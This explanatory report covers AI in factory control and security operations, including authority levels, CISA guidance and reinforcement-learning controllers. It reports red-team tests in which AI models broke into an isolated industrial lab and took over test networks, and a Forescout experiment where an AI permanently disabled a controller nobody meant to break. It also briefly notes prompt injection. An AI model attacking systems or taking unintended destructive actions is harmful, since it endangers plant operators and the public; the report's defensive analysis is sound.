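# AI in factory control and AI in cybersecurity operations: the risks, the supervision they need, and who should write the rules

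## How plants are controlled, how security teams work, and where AI enters

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers on an assembly line or the systems that open and close valves in a refinery. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), the office systems that handle data. A security operations center (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Factories use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when a machine will fail and sometimes to help run it. Security teams use AI to sort alerts and, in some cases, to act on them. In both settings a wrong action does damage quickly, so whoever installs such a system must decide how much it may do on its own, and lawmakers must decide whether one set of rules can cover both.

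### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. Suppose a steam coil must keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment in a fixed cycle. The PLC compares the reading with the target (the set point), computes a new position for the steam valve and sends it to an actuator, the device that moves the valve. If the liquid is too cool, the valve opens further, more steam heats the tank, and the cycle repeats with a new reading. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

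The computation in the middle is often short enough to write on one line. A standard version, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, works from the error *e*, the set point minus the reading:

valve position = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of e over time) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

If the tank is at 78 °C, the error is 2 degrees, and with K₁ at 5 percentage points per degree the first term opens the valve by 10 points. The middle term grows for as long as the error lasts, which keeps the tank from settling slightly too cold. The last term eases the valve back when the temperature is already climbing fast. An engineer can work out from this formula what the valve will do for any history of readings. A learned controller, a control program whose behavior comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules an engineer wrote, usually has no such readable formula.

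Operators use a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI) to watch the process, change set points and adjust the controller. On a single site, such as a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) supervises the whole plant by sending set points to many local controllers and collecting their data. For scattered equipment, such as pipelines or water networks, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same job from a control center, which in NIST's example polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. Loops also nest, so that a result from one loop sets the target for another. AI software that can change only set points, and cannot change a PLC's program, therefore still moves valves.

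Plants with dangerous processes add a safety instrumented system, a separate system whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. For the tank, it might consist of a second sensor, logic unit and steam valve, with the valve shutting at 95 °C whatever the PLC is doing. According to NIST, such systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, so a failure in those controls does not disable them, though some modern designs let the two communicate. This separation limits the harm a bad command from a learned controller can do, but only for hazards that an engineer identified in advance and gave a threshold.

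Safety in this setting means functional safety, the protection of people and property from malfunctioning equipment, while security means protection against attackers. The two can conflict. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is normal in an office, but in a plant it could keep an operator from the controls during an emergency. Under NIST's rule, no security measure may impair safety.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort all this equipment into levels, from the sensors at level 0 to the company's business network at level 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level, some established and some only potential. The table shows a selection.

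| Purdue level | What sits there | An example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | A small pre-trained model on the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | HMIs, SCADA, DCS | A model spots early signs of failing equipment and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | A model forecasts which equipment will need maintenance |
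| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | AI analyzes plant and office data together to detect threats |

Nearly every use in the table produces a warning or a forecast that a person then reads. That starts to change at Level 1, where CISA also mentions models on controllers that balance loads or help hold a known safe state. A controller operates its valve directly, with no operator in between.

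### One alert in a security operations center

A SOC works mostly from the logs that laptops, servers, login services and firewalls keep of their activity. It gathers these logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores them in one searchable place and checks them against detection rules. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, and a match produces an alert.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when a single internet address fails to log in to more than thirty accounts within ten minutes. This pattern suggests a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. One night the rule fires, and the log shows thirty-four failed logins followed by a successful one.

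The next step is alert triage, the first decision on each alert, in which an analyst either closes it or passes it on for investigation. A misconfigured company application can produce the same pattern, and an analyst who recognized it would close the alert in a minute. Here the successful login came from a country where the employee has never worked, so the analyst passes the alert on. The investigator searches the SIEM for everything the account did afterwards and finds a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. That is enough evidence for containment, which stops an attack from spreading. The team disables the account, ends its open sessions and isolates the employee's laptop from the network. If the account had belonged to the payroll software, disabling it would have stopped the payroll.

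Most of a SOC's work starts with alerts like these. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners by the security training company SANS Institute, 86% said that alerts from security software on laptops and servers trigger a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. Fewer (63%) named evidence found by searching for attackers without waiting for an alert. The survey also shows that some security teams see little of the factory floor. Only 16% of respondents said their SOC covers all the at-risk connected equipment outside ordinary IT, a category that includes industrial controls, and another 29% said it covers some.

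### Four kinds of AI, and who uses them

Official documents use the term AI more broadly than most people do. CISA uses a US statute's definition, which includes any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. Under this definition, some safety instrumented systems count as AI, and so does ladder logic, the diagram-like code in many PLCs, although neither learns. The newer difficulties come from systems that do learn, and it helps to group these systems by the kind of output they produce.

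A predictive model produces a number or a label. It might use a pump's vibration record to estimate the probability that the pump will fail this month, or a login record to score how unusual the login is. The output has no effect unless a person or another system acts on it. CISA classifies most AI used at Purdue levels 0 to 3 as predictive.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions. During training, usually in a simulation, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and is adjusted to collect more reward over time. For the heated tank, the reward might fall with every degree of temperature error and every kilogram of steam used. The trained controller would then use less steam where possible, but training would not discourage valve wear because the reward does not include it. None of the examples CISA gives for each level is explicitly a controller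 of this type.

Language models generate text. In a SOC, they summarize alerts, explain suspicious code and draft searches of the log store. CISA notes that their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. This makes them a poor fit for control loops, some of which need deterministic responses, according to NIST. In industrial companies, language models therefore work mainly at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection in security work, because much of their input may come from an attacker, who can word text so that the model treats it as an instruction.

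An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry them out. Microsoft offers one for alert triage. When a relevant alert appears, the agent gathers evidence and classifies the alert as a false alarm or a real threat. If it classifies the alert as a false alarm, it closes it; otherwise, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records its reasons in both cases. Microsoft has fully released the agent for emails that users report as suspicious, and offers a preview for a set of cloud and identity alerts, including those for password sprays. The permissions it requires let it read security data and manage alerts, but not isolate a machine.

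Estimates of how common AI is vary a good deal depending on who answers the survey. The best general figures come from the US government. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Larger firms use it more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the same bureau, the 18% of firms that used AI in some business function accounted for 32% of employment. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks the national data down by industry and finds manufacturing in the lower half, well behind information, finance and professional services. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes adoption in the European Union as modest and highly fragmented, though its interviews ended in April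 2025 and are now rather old.

Security teams report far higher use. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's workflow. The other 43% used them with no agreed place in the process, often on individual analysts' own initiative. In a separate SANS survey, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while the share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%.

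These percentages are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of all businesses, including very small ones, whereas SANS surveys security professionals who chose to answer. The gap between 20% and 79% is probably in the right direction, but its size is unreliable.

Data on AI in plants are even scarcer. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 33% of nearly 700 industrial practitioners surveyed by SANS were deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. That figure combines AI with ordinary automation and concerns monitoring plants more than running them. Neither it nor the Census Bureau's overall rate distinguishes a chatbot in the sales office from a model that controls a valve.

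### Why a plant is not an office

Office security programs typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity of data, then availability. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. The order differs because OT controls physical processes. Many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, while an office can reboot a server and lose only a few minutes. Commands must also arrive on time, since a correct command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one.

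The equipment is also old. NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years, while OT components commonly last 10 to 15 and some systems last more than 20. Many OT systems have little spare memory or computing power, and some run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Each software change needs thorough testing before installation, so a model that needs frequent retraining is a poor fit.

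Switching everything off when in doubt is not always safe. A chemical reactor that loses its cooling pumps may keep producing heat. NIST describes a larger failure in which a power grid's control system loses communications, a large generating unit goes offline, and the resulting imbalance causes spreading blackouts that reach water treatment plants and refineries. Disconnecting a computer also disrupts work, but a SOC analyst can usually reconnect a laptop the next morning.

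Manual operation is a less dependable fallback than it sounds. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of practitioners in the same industrial survey thought their critical processes could sustain safe production manually for more than two days. Another 34% thought they could do so only partly, and 40% did not know. Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, with 62% expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls. However, the sample of security chiefs was small, and few of them supported their belief with routine technical tests.

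Despite these differences, AI that does more than advise can act on an error before anyone has seen it, in both plants and SOCs. When a model only makes recommendations, a mistake has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. If the model can write set points, the PLC may act on a wrong value in its next cycle, possibly within a second. Similarly, an agent that can close alerts can remove a real intrusion from the queue before an analyst has opened it. The wrong set point will at least show up in the tank's temperature, whereas the alert stays closed until someone checks the agent's work or the attacker triggers another alert.

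## Deciding whether to use AI and how much authority to give it

A plant or security team should usually set an AI system's authority separately for each task. A model good enough to recommend a new tank temperature may still be a bad choice for setting it. Average accuracy matters less here than the worst mistake the system could make and how much time people would have to correct it.

### Five steps to a decision

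The procedure below starts from the task and leaves the choice of authority until last.

1. State the task as a result someone can measure, such as "use 5% less steam while keeping the tank within 2 °C of its target".
2. Ask whether an established method without AI would do. An engineer might save most of that steam by retuning the existing control loop.
3. List the worst actions the system could take.
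4. Ask whether people could undo each of them, and how fast.
5. Choose the lowest level of authority that still achieves the task.

The list of worst actions should include whatever the system is able to do, regardless of its purpose. The steam-saving software may have written only set points between 78 and 81 °C in testing, but if the controller doesn't restrict the software to a range, the worst action is writing the highest set point the controller accepts. Likewise, an agent that investigates logins through an administrator's account could disable every account in the company.

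Undoing a mistake takes longer than the reversal itself, because someone has to notice the mistake first. An error is tolerable if

time to notice + time to undo < time until harm

Suppose the software wrongly sets the tank to 92 °C. The liquid warms from 80 °C by half a degree a minute and spoils at 90 °C, so the operator has 20 minutes to prevent the loss. An alarm at 84 °C sounds after 8 minutes, and if closing the valve takes 3 more, the operator has acted by minute 11. With the same software but the alarm at 89 °C, the operator doesn't finish closing the valve until minute 21, and the batch is lost.

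The same test gives some surprising results in a SOC. Isolating a laptop by mistake is a short-lived error, despite sounding drastic, because the employee complains within minutes. Wrongly closing an alert seems harmless and takes seconds to reverse, but it may be weeks before anyone notices. Disabling the payroll software's account falls between the two. An administrator can restore the account in a minute, but if the payment run has already missed the bank's deadline, staff are paid late.

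### Five levels of authority

A level of authority specifies what an AI system may do without a person. The table defines five levels, using the heated tank and the compromised employee account as examples.

| Level | What the system may do | In the plant | In the SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Collect data and describe them | Shows that the tank is using more steam than usual | Summarizes the failed logins and the successful one |
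| Advise | Recommend an action that a person then carries out | Suggests a set point of 78 °C, which the operator types in | Recommends disabling the account, which the analyst does |
| Act after approval | Carry out a specific action once a person agrees | Writes 78 °C to the controller when the operator accepts | Disables the account when the analyst accepts |
| Act within limits | Act alone inside bounds that people set beforehand | Moves the set point between 76 and 82 °C, by at most 1 degree in ten minutes | Isolates employee laptops, at most five an hour, and never servers |
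| Act freely | Take any action its access permits | Chooses any set point and rewrites the PLC's program | Disables any account and isolates any machine, including the payroll server |

Levels of authority apply to individual actions, so a single product can have several. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, can close alerts within limits but cannot isolate a machine.

How well a limit works depends on what enforces it. If the range of 76 to 82 °C appears only in a language model's instructions, the model can still set a value outside it through error or manipulation. A PLC that rejects any value outside the range enforces the limit regardless of what the model outputs. Downstream software can also raise a system's level of authority without anyone deciding to. A forecast is advice when a person reads it, but it becomes a control action once a scheduling program automatically turns it into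 a shutdown order.

The procedure suggests giving the AI modest authority over the tank. If more steam could be saved after retuning the loop, an operator who enters the AI's recommended set point once a shift may achieve most of that saving. Letting the AI change the set point itself, within limits, is worthwhile only if the best set point changes faster than an operator can follow. Requiring a person to approve each change is a middle option, but its safety depends on the approver's limited attention.

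### The joint guidance for plants

The joint guidance that CISA published in December 2025 applies much of this reasoning to industrial sites. Its partners were Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They organized the advice under four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers build it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
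- Consider its use in the OT domain, starting with the business case and going on to data security, vendors and old equipment.
- Establish governance and assurance, which means assigning responsibilities, auditing, and testing the system away from production first.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the plant can fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

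The agencies' table of risks has ten entries, condensed here.

| Risk | How it arises | Possible effects in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attackers manipulate the data, the model or its software | Lost availability, danger to people, a wider break-in |
| Poor data | Good sensor data are hard to collect across scattered equipment | Reduced safety and availability |
| Drift | New data stop resembling the training data, for example after a process change | Lost productivity, reduced safety |
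| Lack of explainability | Staff cannot trace why the model gave an output | Slower recovery, harder troubleshooting |
| Alarm errors | Mistaken alarms distract operators | Needless downtime, further human error |
| Regulatory compliance | Rules and standards keep changing, and audit trails are hard to produce | Safety risks, financial losses |
| Dependency | Operators miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | Reliance on the technology, harder troubleshooting |
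| Interoperability | Equipment uses different protocols and data formats | Higher maintenance costs, harder recovery |
| Complexity | AI adds parts to the overall system | Safety risks, harder troubleshooting |
| Unreliability | The model decides wrongly or invents plausible information | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, halted production |

The table gives no probabilities or ranking, so it can serve as a checklist but cannot settle a decision by itself. Several of the risks arise even when the AI controls nothing, including alarm errors and fading manual skills, which are mostly problems with systems that advise. Giving the AI less authority therefore removes the fastest way for an error to cause damage, but much of the risk remains.

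CISA illustrates the business case with a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before it buys anything, the company decides that data collection must not use more than 80% of network bandwidth, the system must log access to the data, and false alarms must be rare and give enough context to act on. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness (a standard measure of how productively equipment runs) rises by 10%.

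The example usefully sets numerical targets in advance, but the only risk it mentions is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could cost far more, particularly if the maintenance team has stopped its own inspections because the model flagged no problems. The targets also compare the plant only with its own past performance, although a simple vibration alarm might have achieved the same improvement. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell owners to consider an established capability before a novel AI one. Owners could follow that advice by testing the vibration alarm alongside the model.

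Keeping false alarms rare is also harder than it sounds. The agencies advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a company has 100 generators, of which one fails in a typical month. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines will produce, on average, 0.9 correct warnings a month and about 5 false ones. Roughly five of every six warnings are wrong, even though the vendor could fairly advertise the model as 95% accurate. That may be acceptable if each warning leads to a ten-minute inspection, but not if each one leads to a shutdown.

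The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where an AI updates control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person can step in. They also advise owners to decide in advance how bad the AI's output must get before the plant goes back to a system without AI. Of the five levels, this advice favors reading and advising, accepts action within limits if the limits are strong, and does not support acting freely.

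The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because the models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible falsehoods. This advice covers only safety decisions, so it does not apply to a language model that drafts a maintenance report from exported data, unless someone later uses the report to decide whether a machine is safe to run.

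The document's disclaimer describes all actions under the guidance as voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. The guidance provides no penalty for a company that departs from it, but a regulator, insurer or customer could still ask the company why it did.

### How fast attackers have become

The main argument for giving AI more authority is that attackers now use AI too, and a defense that waits for people will lose. The most striking evidence is a test in which Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and defense contractor, let AI models attack an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They worked through unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromise at the network's perimeter,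 they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the AI manipulated equipment within the same 16 minutes, while Townsend gives that time only for reaching the control network. On Townsend's account, a defender might still have some time left after the attacker reaches the network.

On either reading, the 16 minutes were measured in a laboratory, starting after the attacker had broken through the outer boundary. A real plant with different equipment and barriers would give a different time. The attacker also succeeded every time, so the test cannot show a plant owner which defense would have stopped it.

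Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes both the company's findings on attackers and a new product in its line of AI-based defenses. The article reports that the company's defensive "playbooks" cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing. If that figure holds outside Booz Allen's own tests, prepared defenders have much better odds than the eight scenarios suggest.

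AI models can, however, carry out cyberattacks. The Cyber Weapon Index (Booz Allen, 2026) is a separate set of tests in which each model controls an attacking computer by itself. Booz Allen repeats each test and checks the results against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the model's own account. In the October 2026 update, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. US developers restrict such use of their models, and some of the models refused to attack. But defenders cannot count on these restrictions and refusals, because one Chinese model that attacks successfully, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own computer, where no developer can monitor it.

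Attacking the controllers themselves appears harder. In tests reported on September 1, 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude models to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to work on a similar one. They succeeded, but a specialist had to steer the AI away from dead ends and supply missing analysis. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. However, once the central obstacle was out of the way, the AI produced two working variants in 12 minutes.

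The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably need less help. When the researchers asked the AI to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the controller, which nobody had intended. Forescout concludes that the more immediate danger is an authorized agent taking a wrong action on a physical system. That conclusion also applies to defensive agents, which weakens the case for removing restrictions on them to counter fast attackers.

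### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Real attackers already use AI against industrial controllers, though their known activity has not gone as far as the laboratory results. In August 2026, five US agencies reported in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against American installations of a widely used family of controllers. The targets included models built for safety functions, so a plant should not assume that attackers cannot reach its safety equipment. The agencies judge that the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to produce such scripts.

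Attacks have also had physical consequences. According to Cybersecurity Dive, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states in the summer of 2026, changing passwords and temporarily leaving operators unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service, and others had sewage floods. These should not be counted as AI attacks. Forescout treats attacks on exposed controllers at US water facilities as proof that intruders do not need sophisticated methods when a controller is reachable from the internet.

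Such cases are still uncommon. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. It also reports that Dragos, another industrial security company, found that several groups are now studying how control loops work and how to disrupt them. SANS, drawing on Dragos's research, describes attackers who often form their intent months before they act.

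Fast attacks are an observed problem in office networks. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* collects other firms' measurements, including a ReliaQuest study in which attackers took 34 minutes to move from the first machine to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of real intrusions reached data theft within 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier. Attacks on plants have so far reached such speed mainly in the laboratory, although an attacker who enters through the office network may move just as fast in the plant.

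### A time budget: 40 minutes against 16

Suppose a SOC receives an alert about an intruder heading for the plant. The alert waits 20 minutes in a queue, an analyst investigates for 15, and a manager takes 5 to approve containment. That takes 40 minutes in total, and an attacker as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory would have reached the control network 24 minutes before the approval. The SOC's durations are illustrative, but they show which changes help.

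| Change | Queue | Investigation | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 minutes |
| AI contains without approval | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 minutes |
| AI moves urgent alerts to the front | 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 minutes |
| AI also gathers the evidence in advance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 minutes |

Removing the manager's approval saves the least time and still leaves the SOC 19 minutes late. Most of the delay comes before anyone has a decision to make, and AI can shorten that part even if it is only allowed to read and advise. With both improvements, one person still judges the evidence, another still approves, and containment comes 4 minutes before the attacker arrives. The company could also shorten the manager's 5 minutes by deciding beforehand which actions the analyst on duty may take alone.

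These savings carry risks. Moving one alert forward makes others wait, so a poor ranking could delay review of the real attack. An analyst who reviews evidence for 5 minutes instead of 15 also depends on which evidence the AI collected. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, by the industrial security company Insane Cyber, describes one way to make a quick review safer. The company's system labels each statement as something the model observed, inferred or assumed, and links observations to specific network data. If the model concludes that something might explode, the question goes directly to a licensed engineer. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the labels would help an analyst decide where to spend the 5 minutes.

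The 12-minute process also has little slack. The attacker's 16 minutes start at the break-in and the SOC's 12 start at the alert, so if the alert fires 5 minutes late, the SOC responds too late. In ReliaQuest's four-minute case, any process that requires human approval is unlikely to be fast enough. The argument for automatic action is strongest here, and ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen recommends letting AI handle triage and initial response in seconds, under authority that leaders have defined. It is reasonable to let AI act within limits on an employee's laptop. The confidence required before it acts depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed attack.

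The same permission does not extend to plant equipment, where isolating an operator's workstation could leave the people running the process unable to see it when they most need to. The US Department of War warns that standard IT security approaches can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous" in OT. The link between the office and the plant is a better candidate for automatic disconnection, provided the company has tested that the plant runs safely without it. The company can follow Forescout's advice and decide before an attack which responses to delegate, under what constraints, and how to reverse them.

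### Buying time with barriers

The other way to stop an attack in time is to slow the attacker down. Segmentation does this by dividing a network into zones and restricting what can cross between them. If the alert fires 5 minutes after the break-in and the unimproved process takes 40 minutes, the SOC needs the attacker to take more than 45 minutes to reach the target. Barriers that add half an hour to the laboratory's 16 minutes would be enough, even without AI.

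A plant has to test whether a given barrier adds half an hour, especially since Booz Allen's models adapted when blocked. But segmentation can also remove a route, which stops every attack that depends on it, whereas automating every step of the SOC's work can save at most 40 minutes. Segmentation also works when no alert fires, which matters because few SOCs in Crowley's survey covered all their industrial equipment.

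The official advice on the Siemens threat follows this logic. NSA and its partners tell owners to find all their controllers, patch them, take them off the internet, tighten access and watch for unauthorized activity. They add that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realize their controllers are exposed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, argues that the answer is "not simply better AI detection" and that companies should deny attackers a path to the critical system. OPSWAT sells products for this purpose, but the agencies also recommend cutting off attackers' access.

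In most plants, segmenting the network is likely to give defenders more time than automatic containment would, so it should come first. Segmentation helps less in an office network, where people and machines must connect freely, and automatic containment is more useful there.

How much authority a company gives its plant's AI affects how well the plant's network can be isolated from outside. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. This one-way link is enough for an AI that only reads data or gives advice, because an operator can type in the recommended set point. An AI outside the network that writes the set point itself, even after approval, needs a connection into the network, which an attacker may also be able to use. A company that wants to give the AI that authority can run the model inside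 the plant network instead, but must then maintain it there.

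## Running a learned controller and keeping it within safe limits

A learned controller can damage a plant even when no one attacks it. It may meet conditions that its training did not cover, optimize for a goal that an engineer specified badly, or send the right command too late. A chemical plant in Japan has nonetheless run one for more than four years. Its engineers chose an unusually suitable task and kept conventional safeguards around the controller.

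### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, the controller bases each action, such as opening the valve by 5 points, on the state, which is what it can observe at that moment. For the heated tank, the state might be the temperature, its rate of change, the flow of cold liquid into the tank and the position of the steam valve. Training adjusts the controller until it tends to pick, in each state, the action that leads to the highest total reward:

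total = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose the tank is at 78 °C, 2 degrees too cool, and the reward each minute is minus the temperature error in degrees, minus 0.2 for every kilogram of steam. Over three minutes, ignoring γ, two possible actions might compare like this:

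| Action | Error in each minute | Steam per minute | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve alone | 2, 2, 2 | 4 kg | −8.4 |
| Open the valve further | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 6 kg | −5.6 |

Opening the valve scores better, so training makes the controller more likely to do that in similar states. An untrained controller chooses almost at random, which would ruin a real batch. Engineers therefore usually train it in a simulator, a set of equations that imitates the plant. The simulator's errors then carry over to the controller. If the simulated coil heats the liquid faster than the real one, the controller learns to open the valve too little.

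The PID formula, by contrast, uses a single error and three constants. A learned controller can weigh many readings together and act before an error appears, for example by adding steam as soon as the cold inflow increases. Conventional controllers can do this too, but an engineer has to build in each such link. PID's middle term removes a lasting error even if the engineer was somewhat wrong about how the tank behaves, which a learned controller may not be able to do.

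A controller could also keep learning after installation, but this makes its earlier tests less relevant. ISO/IEC (2024) warn in TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, that continuous improvement moves a model progressively away from the behavior that engineers rigorously tested. Freezing the controller before it enters service avoids this problem but leaves it unable to adapt when the plant changes.

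### Four years on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its Yokkaichi plant and purifies it by distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points. In one distillation column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID control nor advanced process control, which coordinates several loops, had fully solved the problem.

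ENEOS and Yokogawa, a manufacturer of industrial control systems, had a reinforcement learning controller run the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. At their usual pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller, which used 40% less steam than manual control.

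The controller has since become routine. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, who said it had run in production for more than four years without model-related problems. Sakura also described how the team introduced it:

1. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
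2. Engineers reviewed the controller's actions, and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behavior or see a clear energy benefit.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted.
4. The controller then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

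ENEOS moved the system from advising to acting within limits, two of the five levels of authority, only after half a year of evidence from the real column. The task also suited automation. If people had managed the column with a correction every 15 minutes, they probably had time to notice a mistake and take over.

All the evidence comes from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The 40% saving is in the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption, and it is relative to human operators. It therefore does not show that a learned controller would beat a well-tuned conventional one where the conventional one works. Sakura drew a similar conclusion and advised against replacing PID loops that already work well.

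In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same control model could remain in use after modifications during the plant's shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version, revised with data from the first test, that entered service in April 2022 after the scheduled shutdown. That version may well have coped with later changes without further revision, but a plant owner should still budget for revising the model and for the testing each revision requires.

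The largest follow-up is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together to remove acidic gases from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the amine. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10% to 15% lower use of amine and steam, about 5% lower power use and much less manual intervention. The companies again trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, connected to a control system that kept the existing safety functions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not include the length of the trial or how often operators had to step in.

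### How a learned controller fails by itself

Drift can be hard to see because the controller may partly compensate for it. Suppose scale builds up on the steam coil, so that opening the valve by 10 points now warms the liquid by 1.5 degrees instead of 2. A controller that learned a fixed link between readings and valve positions may leave the tank half a degree too cool. The operator sees a small, steady error and may ignore it. A better warning sign is the gap between the temperature the simulator predicts after each action and the temperature the sensor measures. If that gap grows over several weeks, either the plant or the sensor has changed.

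A controller can also enter a state that was missing from its training. A simulator fitted to two years of normal operation contains no cold start after a power cut and no temperature sensor stuck at 80 °C. In such a state the controller still produces a valve position, with no sign that the position is a guess. ISO/IEC point out that a model is wrong where its training data leave out important cases, and that repeated training on common cases can steer it away from rare but critical ones. The missing data are hard to get because plants avoid dangerous states and so have few records of them. CISA and its partners recommend using operators' expertise to fill such gaps. An attacker can also push the controller into an unfamiliar state by manipulating sensor data.

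A badly specified reward is harder to catch, since the controller then does exactly what its training encouraged. In the earlier example, raising the penalty for steam from 0.2 to 2 per kilogram changes the totals to −30 for leaving the valve alone and −38 for opening it, so the controller would learn to save steam by keeping the tank cold. An engineer would notice that quickly, but subtler errors can come from γ. With one-minute steps and γ at 0.99, a penalty five hours away counts for only 5% of its full value, so the controller may save steam now even if that spoils product later. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the ENEOS algorithm with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building process knowledge into it.

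Late outputs matter most when the process moves quickly. Suppose a model in a distant data center controls a tank whose level rises by 2 cm a second. The model usually answers in a fifth of a second, but if one answer takes 5 seconds, the level will have risen 10 cm by the time it arrives. A low average response time doesn't rule out such delays, so the buyer should ask for the slowest response time under load. The PLC should also discard any command older than a set age and stop waiting for the model after a fixed deadline.

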